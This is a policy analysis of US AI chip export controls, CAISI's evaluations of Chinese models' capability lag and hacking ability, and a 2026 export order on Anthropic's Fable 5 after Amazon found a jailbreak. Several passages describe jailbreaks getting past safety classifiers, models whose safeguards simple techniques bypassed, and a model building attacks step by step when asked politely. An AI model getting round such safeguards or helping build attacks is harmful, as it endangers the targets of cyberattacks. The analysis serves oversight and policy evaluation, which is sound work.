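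The United States can consistently promote chip sales to allies while blocking sales to rivals, and exporters in the program still have to obey the export rules. But the two policies can conflict for countries in between. Malaysia, for example, might be a good customer for an American package, but it is also on the new list of countries where BIS fears diversion. The Secretary of Commerce decides which packages to promote and also oversees the bureau that licenses the chips in them. The three departments he consults on packages also review license applications, so the center has no part in either procedure.

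The center could easily take part in this program, because every package includes models. A foreign government deciding whether to buy a package would want to know how easily attackers can hijack its agents, and CAISI has already tested several American models for this. But this work would support chip sales and do little to bring safety evidence into decisions on restricting them.

### What model tests could add

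There is a good argument that chip policy mostly doesn't need model tests, which would make the center's absence unremarkable. Megaspeed was a matter for customs officers and intelligence agencies. The H20 reversal depended on how badly American factories needed Chinese magnets and on whether Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, could replace Nvidia's products. Kessler estimated in testimony to a House committee in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. That estimate is much more useful for predicting the effect of a ban on Nvidia's chips than a model's score on a mathematics benchmark.

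Test results also arrive late. A model that CAISI tests today was trained on chips its developer got a year or more ago, while a license officer has to consider models that don't exist yet. Limits on hardware are much easier to enforce, because a laboratory can measure a chip's memory bandwidth in an afternoon. A rule that depended on what a buyer's future models could do would be almost impossible to apply at the border.

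The government's own aims are a reason to use both kinds of evidence. Officials want to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on rented chips, so someone has to decide which models count as advanced and how much computing they take. The limit of 12 million units allows 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. That is strict compared with the threshold that Biden's officials used for the most powerful models, 10^26 operations. A company running at full speed would need more than four years to reach that threshold.

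The limit looks looser when compared with the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3 model, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, based on the model's published size and amount of training data. A company renting just under the limit and running the chips at 40% of their full speed could do that in about four months.

How much that should worry BIS depends on what such a model can do, which CAISI has measured. DeepSeek built both R1 and V3.1 on V3, but V3.1, released seven months after R1, solved more than twice as many Cybench hacking problems. Developers can apparently make a model of the same size much more capable without repeating the part of training that uses the most computing power. A fixed limit on computing power therefore allows more capable models over time, and regular tests are a good way to detect this.

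The delay in testing matters less for chips used to run models. Anyone with enough H200s can download Kimi K2 Thinking today and run thousands of copies at once. CAISI found that the model could exploit about half of the known software flaws in one benchmark. The abilities of existing open-weight models are therefore a large part of what a buyer of these chips gets.

Model tests seem useful for setting and revising the limits in rules, but much less useful for decisions about a particular buyer, which usually depend on who the buyer is and where the chips will go. The remote-access limit would be a good place to start using them. Morrison Foerster lists it among the issues on which companies should consider commenting, and BIS could still choose another number after the comment period.

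## How far Chinese models lag, 2026

In its 2025 evaluations, CAISI compared Chinese and American models one benchmark at a time, so readers could cite whichever result supported their view. In 2026 it also combined the scores into a single figure, the capability lag, which is the number of months by which a model trails the first American model of equal measured ability. On May 1, CAISI (2026) put the lag of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a new open-weight model, at about eight months.

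CAISI's estimate that Chinese models lag by eight months doesn't show that chip controls have delayed Chinese developers by eight months. The estimate depends on how CAISI calculates it, and chips are only one of the factors that affect it.

### From test scores to months

CAISI adapted its method from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The theory estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty at the same time, from a table of which students answered which questions correctly. In CAISI's version, the students are 35 AI models and the questions are the tasks in 16 benchmarks.

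Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI chose this version of the theory, the simplest, because it predicts scores well. But it gives each model a single ability score, so it can't represent a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking.

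CAISI gave equal weight to five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Within each domain, it weighted the benchmarks equally. It tested V4 on nine benchmarks, including three in mathematics and only one in abstract reasoning, so the abstract reasoning benchmark counts as much as the three mathematics benchmarks combined.

The results use a scale like chess ratings, on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, and that 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. In July CAISI described the scale as a tenfold increase in odds for every 400 points, which makes the multiple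 about 14 but still gives about 93%.

The same gap makes more difference on some tasks than on others. GPT-5.5 would solve about 58% of the tasks that V4 solves 10% of the time, and 99% of those that V4 solves 90% of the time. The gap also looks smaller in the average score of a benchmark that mixes hard and easy tasks. If V4 solved 5% of the tasks in the hard half of a benchmark and 95% in the easy half, it would average 50% and GPT-5.5 only about 70%.

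To convert differences in points into months, CAISI plots each country's frontier models by release date and fits a straight line to them. A frontier model is one that beats every earlier model from the same country. CAISI found that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months. Comparing individual models gives the same lag, since V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

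The statistical error is small and probably matters much less than the choice of tests. If V4 matched GPT-5, the American frontier rose about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 was 28 points either way, which is about two weeks of progress at that rate.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The table gives the percentage scores of GPT-5.5, V4 and GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai that CAISI tested two months later.

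| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking competition problems) | 70.5 | 32 (partly estimated) | 39.3 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser engine) | 40.7 | Not tested | 21.4 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78.0 | 43.8 | 41.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 81.0 | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad-level science) | 79.0 | 73.5 | 74.5 |
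| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 95.5 | 90.4 | 91.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 46 | Not tested |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 100.0 | 97.1 | 98.6 |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96.4 | 96.4 | 95.5 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 98.7 | 95.7 | 97.8 |

V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, where both scored close to the maximum. Most of the lag comes from lower scores on hacking, abstract puzzles and PortBench.

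DeepSeek's own results imply that V4 lags by about two months, compared with the eight months CAISI found. They put V4 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. V4 did worse in CAISI's comparison mainly on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. Two of these, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, are not public. A developer can tune a model to public tests, or the answers can end up in its training data by accident, but neither helps much with tasks the developer has never seen.

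I would trust CAISI's figure more than DeepSeek's.

CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA, so a faulty setup is unlikely to explain the difference. Giving abstract puzzles a fifth of the weight is still a judgment, and a different mix of tests would have produced a different estimate of the lag in months.

V4's hacking score is less reliable than its other scores. V4 attempted only some of the 285 problems in CTF-Archive-Diamond, and CAISI, which didn't say how many, used its statistical model to estimate the full score. This is a reasonable method, but it assumes that a single ability explains all of a model's results. CTF-Archive-Diamond was also the only hacking benchmark in the evaluation, and hacking is probably the domain that matters most for national security.

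In its key findings, CAISI described the size of the gap but not whether it was growing, and called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, however, presented the result as a sign that Chinese models were losing ground.

CAISI reversed its 2025 finding that DeepSeek was behind on cost. It compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found with similar performance and token prices. V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI could compare, and cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini across them.

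The range is wide because DeepSeek charged more than OpenAI for new input ($1.74 per million tokens, against $0.75), but much less for input the model had already processed and somewhat less for output. An agent that reread a million tokens it had already processed, took in 50,000 new ones and wrote 20,000 would cost about 17 cents with V4 and 20 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. Reading a new document of 100,000 tokens and writing a 1,000-token summary would cost 18 cents with V4 and 8 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

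These are prices, and a developer can sell below cost. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that leading Chinese developers were running heavy losses while receiving state funds and subsidized computing. V4's low price is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek had plenty of chips.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It found the model similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. Those dates imply a lag of about six months overall and a little over four months in hacking.

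The table gives reason to doubt that China has gained two months on the United States since V4. Outside hacking, GLM-5.2 and V4 score within about two points of each other on every benchmark they share, which is within the margin of error. Yet CAISI matched V4 with GPT-5, from August 2025, and GLM-5.2 with a model four months newer. GLM-5.2's better hacking partly explains the newer match. Another reason may be that CAISI had since stopped counting abstract reasoning, on which V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points.

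Z.ai, like DeepSeek, rated its model more highly than CAISI did. The company placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI made some effort to show the model at its best, using Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

The results on safeguards were mixed. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, a big improvement on the DeepSeek models of 2025. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that CAISI's software tailored to each model, though not as long as closed American models did. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed.

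But the model never refused any of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build a working attack step by step. Its safeguards seem to react more to malicious wording than to the task itself, so they offer little protection against a criminal who words a request politely. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

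The lag in hacking can be misleading about the risk of misuse, because an attacker may get more help from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses. CAISI turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do, but the public gets versions with the safeguards on.

### Independent estimates

The research group Epoch AI has its own index, which also combines many benchmarks. For each day since 2023, Epoch took the best Chinese model at the time and calculated how long ago an American model had first scored higher. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. At the end of 2025, when the data stop, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. These results are consistent with CAISI's estimate of eight months.

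Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones for January to May 2026. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because almost all leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. Epoch found an average lag of four months under a generous rule, which counted an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model had to score higher, the lag was six months.

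Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on its index since the first reasoning models. Dividing the average gap of 8 points by that rate gives a third estimate of the lag from the same data, about seven months.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, explains why such estimates differ. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. Epoch scored Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, at 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. Matching Kimi with GPT-5 gives a lag of more than eight months, and matching it with Gemini gives five. The writer prefers to compare fitted trend lines, as CAISI does.

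Epoch warns that its 2026 figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which the index mostly lacks, and American companies don't always release their best models. After correcting for both, the lag in the first half of 2026 seems to be about six to eight months.

Some widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives 2.7%, from Stanford's annual AI Index. These figures are consistent with a lag of several months, because a percentage gap depends heavily on how hard the tests are. V4 scored 3% lower than GPT-5.5 on one mathematics benchmark and 55% lower on the hacking benchmark.

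### Hacking ability after July

CAISI ran its next test jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the best American models.

One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the American models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

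In the other test, models attacked a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would probably be harder to attack.

The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months. Kimi's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone, so they gave it a wider margin of error.

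Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did better. On September 17 CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete attacks on its own, as could Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced five months earlier and limited to trusted defenders. They also found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also found GLM-5.3 strong at hacking.

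The House committees cited both findings and concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. The measurements don't firmly support this. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's hacking index and found that GLM-5.3 performed about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The difference between five months and six to seven is also small, given how much the choice of tests matters.

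The committees' argument about danger is stronger. A constant lag becomes more worrying as models improve. Models with abilities that Anthropic considered too risky for general release in April were available to download by September. Models behind the frontier can also be used to do harm. The House Homeland Security Committee describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in the early fall. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

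### The distillation accusation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects its answers and reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. This takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch.

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had breached the American companies' terms of use by extracting billions of tokens since late 2024, partly through resellers that hid where the requests came from. They said distillation was core to the Chinese companies' strategy and had shortened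 development and reduced costs.

The dates in the accusation are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used outputs from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek had released both R1 and V3 by January 2025, and the two American models came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they gave. The inconsistency looks like careless drafting and doesn't refute the accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the details.

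Turner reports in *Chinese Z.ai Challenges US Frontier Models* that the software company Graphistry found GLM-5.2's answers unusually similar to those of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Distillation would produce such similar answers, but the similarity doesn't prove that Z.ai broke any rules. Z.ai neither confirmed nor denied it.

China's government rejected the accusation the next day, ahead of planned talks between the two countries (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). A commerce ministry spokesperson called it groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on it, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson also described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. This is mostly a defense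 of the practice, and American agencies agree that distillation can be legitimate.

### What a lag can say about compute controls

The effect of chip controls on the lag is the difference between the actual lag and the lag Chinese developers would have had if they could buy any chip they wanted. Nobody can observe the second lag, but some lag would be likely even with free trade in chips, because American companies had a head start and more money. If Chinese developers would have been two months behind without the controls, an actual lag of eight months would mean the controls had delayed them by six months, whereas if they would have been eight months behind anyway, the controls would not have delayed them at all.

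Distillation makes the problem worse because it can hide an effect of the controls. DeepSeek might be 14 months behind, rather than eight, if it had to rely on its own chips instead of copying other models. Copying may also keep the lag fairly steady, since a company can't copy a model before it exists but can start soon after it is available. In that case, selling China more or fewer chips might change the lag only slightly as long as copying remains easy.

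The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. This is plausible because American companies block many hacking requests, which leaves fewer hacking answers to copy. But the agencies also accused Z.ai of distillation, and its GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

The lag also depends on how BIS enforced the controls. Chinese developers may have obtained smuggled chips through companies like Megaspeed, and they rented computing abroad before the November rule. A short lag might therefore mean that chips matter little, or that developers got plenty of them despite the controls.

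Stockpiles delay the effect of any export control. Chips that a company bought legally before a new control keep working for years, so a model from 2026 may depend heavily on purchases from 2023 or 2024. Even if the controls are working, the lag may not grow until those chips wear out or become too slow to compete.

Domestic chips could shrink the effect over time. Turner reports that Z.ai adapted GLM-5.2 to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, but Qinkai Zheng, a technical lead at the company, would not confirm whether Z.ai had trained it on Chinese or foreign hardware. Running a model is easier than training one, so the adaptation doesn't show that Huawei can replace Nvidia for both. Z.ai made GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, despite being on BIS's Entity List. It may have used little American hardware, or hardware that it bought before the listing or obtained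 by getting around it.

Developers also learn to do more with the same chips. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, and that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with 5 × 10^26, or 86 times as many. The two models have almost the same score on Epoch's index. GPT-5, released five and a half months before Kimi K2.5, took about 11 times as many operations and scored slightly higher. Epoch labels both American estimates speculative, and Moonshot may have saved computing power by distilling. Even so, training with ten or more times as much compute seems to have put American developers ahead by months rather than years.

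Chips could still matter despite that finding. The estimates cover the training of one model and leave out the experiments that led to it and the chips needed to serve customers. A chip shortage might reduce the number of experiments or slow service well before it lowered a benchmark score.

The lag in months also depends on how fast American companies are moving. A gap of 460 points is about eight and a half months when the frontier rises by 54 points a month. If American progress were twice as fast, the same gap would be just over four months, and Chinese developers would appear to have gained ground even though the gap in points hadn't changed. Officials who want to follow the effect of controls should therefore look at points as well as months.

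It is hard to argue that export controls have kept China years behind when no estimate of the lag since 2023 exceeds 14 months, or that China has caught up when private tests still show a large gap. The figures are compatible with nearly any view of the controls between those extremes.

Better evidence would have to include roughly how many chips each Chinese developer has. With those numbers, BIS could check whether developers with more chips were closer to the frontier, and whether progress slowed a year or two after a control took effect. CAISI's evaluations of V4 and GLM-5.2 do not include estimates of the computing power used to train either model.

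Even without intelligence on Chinese data centers, CAISI could estimate what a shipment of H200s could do with the best Chinese models. Its staff ran both models on rented servers with H200s and newer Nvidia chips, so they could measure how many copies of each model a given number of H200s can run. Such an estimate would be more useful to a licensing officer than a lag in months, but CAISI didn't include one in either evaluation.

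## The export order on Anthropic's models, June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers against two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, developed by the San Francisco company Anthropic. The department withdrew the order after 18 days. Anthropic says CAISI tested the safeguards on one of the models before the withdrawal. This is the only known case in which a single decision involved both CAISI's testing and BIS's export powers.

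### The launch of June 9

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Anthropic had limited the earlier Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a program called Project Glasswing, because the model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks without human help. On June 9, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few of these defenders and released Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, to everyone.

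An important part of those safeguards was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the model from answering when something looks harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company set them. They block clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of attacks, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for security holes, which defenders also do. They also block many requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" annoys programmers who ask ordinary questions, but it means that anyone who gets only slightly past the classifiers should still get nothing dangerous.

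The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic did not name the American agencies involved, but CAISI was probably among them, since early testing was the purpose of its 2024 agreement with the company.

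Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government about the release date several times and that nobody objected. CEPA, a think tank, later wrote that the government had "reviewed and cleared" Fable 5. "Cleared" is probably too strong, because the tests were voluntary and no agency had a procedure for approving a model.

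Anthropic's relations with the administration were already poor. In February the Defense Department had labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. A federal judge in California later called the label unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the department (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

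Officials also had a newer grievance over Glasswing. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, relay a Washington Post report that the administration approved a list of 111 organizations to receive Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecom company after the government asked it to. According to the Post, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic spying agency, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

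### Amazon's warning, June 11

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way to get the model to identify flaws in software, which the classifiers should have blocked. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the findings.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger AI-powered attacks posed to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy stressed his concern about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

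At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. Bessent, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles held an emergency meeting, according to the Korean news site Digital Today, which cited Politico. White House officials also asked the NSA to help review the problem. The NSA replied that Fable 5's safeguards could be stripped away, which prompted the restrictions, according to the news report *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

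### The letter of June 12

Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick took part in the effort to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Other senior officials, including at least one from Commerce, joined for parts of it. According to Anthropic, the government gave it 90 minutes, starting at 1 p.m. on Friday, to take down both models. The government cited a national security threat but gave no details.

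Anthropic left the models up. At 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the deadline, it received an is-informed letter, a private notice from Commerce telling a specific company that it needs an export license. Lutnick, who oversees both BIS and NIST, had signed the letter himself and could easily have asked CAISI for its opinion.

Anthropic now needed a license to make either model available to anyone abroad, or to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut down both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5 became public.

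### Two accounts of what went wrong

Officials and people close to Anthropic disagree about most of what happened before the letter. Much of the dispute appeared in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, where a senior official accused the company of recklessness and a source close to it denied nearly every detail. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that White House adviser David Sacks made the government's case in public. The table combines these accounts with those in Axios and Digital Today and with Anthropic's statements.

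| Question | Officials' version | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|
| When did the talks begin? | Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to withdraw Fable 5 | The initial call was a demand to take it down within 90 minutes |
| Could officials reach chief executive Dario Amodei? | It took about 75 minutes, and the company said he was at a wellness retreat | Executives were in touch within 15 minutes, and there was no retreat |
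| Did the company refuse to fix the problem? | Yes, Amodei said it was not a serious risk | No, and officials gave it no details to work from |
| What did the jailbreak unlock? | The full hacking abilities of Mythos | Routine defensive work that weaker models can also do |
| Why did it end in export controls? | They were a last resort | It was a misunderstanding |

These versions can be reconciled. If a company calls a risk minor and asks for evidence, officials in a hurry may well take that as a refusal. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, and the models were still available when the letter arrived. Anthropic therefore clearly declined to withdraw the models, but there is less evidence that it refused to repair them.

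Sacks argued that Anthropic had always told others to put safety first but had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. The challenge is fair, since Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous for the public. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had also warned Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of Trump's executive order on AI, signed on June 2. Anthropic answered that withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak would set a standard that no developer could meet.

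The main factual dispute is over what the jailbreak made possible. Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that GPT-5.5, its own older Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also identify them. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 did not deprive them of anything in the report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask.

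However, Anthropic's comparison covers only the answers that Amazon collected. The same technique might have worked on harder problems that only a Mythos-class model can solve. The NSA may have tried this, since it told the White House that the safeguards could be removed, but its review is not public. A good test would have used the technique on attacks that other models could not complete and counted how many Fable 5 completed. CAISI had much of the expertise for such a test because it had measured other models' hacking ability and resistance to jailbreaks.

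The jailbreak also doesn't explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5. The few users of Mythos 5 were vetted partners who already had its hacking abilities, so they had little need to jailbreak Fable 5. Semafor reported another concern, that China might gain access to Mythos or copy it through distillation. That concern fits the scope of the letter better, as well as the earlier argument over the Korean telecom company. Amazon's warning may have given officials an opportunity to impose a control that some of them already wanted. In that case, no test of Fable 5's safeguards could have resolved all of their concerns.

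### Whether anyone asked CAISI first

There is no public evidence that CAISI examined the jailbreak before Lutnick sent the letter. Reporters instead name the NSA, which had already been asking for controls and so was not the most neutral judge. Only about a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the letter, too little time for a thorough test. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that Trump's June 2 order had divided model testing among several security agencies instead of giving CAISI the central role. Officials therefore had no particular reason to call CAISI first.

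On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick to explain the technical evaluations behind the letter and to name the agencies, contractors or outside evaluators that had prepared them (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models by the same standard. One of the four was Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had wanted to rename the AI Safety Institute.

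In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks," according to S&P Global (2026). When a member pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that CAISI, another part of Commerce, was responsible for assessment.

Kessler may have meant that CAISI had assessed the jailbreak, or only that assessing models is CAISI's job. The second seems more likely, because the committee was suggesting that he had shut down a product after a competitor's chief executive complained, and a CAISI finding from before the letter would have been a strong reply. He could also have been thinking of the government's tests before the launch. In any case, he did not claim that BIS had studied the model. The bureau acted on evidence from elsewhere, and the only sources that reporters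 have identified are the NSA and the companies that called.

Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said that they didn't need to. An is-informed letter is the fastest tool BIS has, but it gives testers the fewest chances to give their views, because it skips the stage of an ordinary license review at which other departments could ask CAISI for help.

### The partial release of June 26

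By Sunday, June 14, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington. The talks stalled on Tuesday with the controls still in place. Herrera and Nolan write that officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. By Thursday, Politico was reporting progress on a deal that would restore both models and include a joint method for judging future jailbreaks.

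On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained under export control.

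Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes much of the letter. Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks," and Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. He also reserved the right to change the list or the license requirement at any time. He does not mention a test or a testing agency in the quoted passages. "Diversion" is an export-control term for goods reaching the wrong users, so the decision seems to have depended mostly on who would get the model.

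The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an export order. OpenAI said that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default.

### The withdrawal of June 30 and CAISI's test

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), 18 days had passed since Anthropic pulled the models.

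The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. The company says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. But it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, gives the success rate as 99.9%, and the difference could matter for a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, that would fall to about 10%. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic says that the rare answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Still, the government had accepted a safeguard that fell well short of being impossible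 to bypass.

Anthropic then wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested "both our prior and new safeguards" and agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong." This is the company's own account, published on the day it needed to reassure customers. Anthropic did not say when CAISI ran the tests, how many attacks it tried or how often they worked. CyberScoop's mention of a CAISI "stress test" also relies on Anthropic.

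If Anthropic has reported the verdict correctly, the word "prior" means that the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter. The letter could still have been justified, because even excellent safeguards can have a hole, and Amazon had found one. But if CAISI had reached this view before the launch, then on June 12 Commerce already had expert evidence against a sweeping order and apparently did not use it.

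Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The newsletter also describes a letter in which he said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, notify the government of malicious activity and collaborate on future releases. Anthropic's own list of promises was longer and included earlier access for government testers, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their research.

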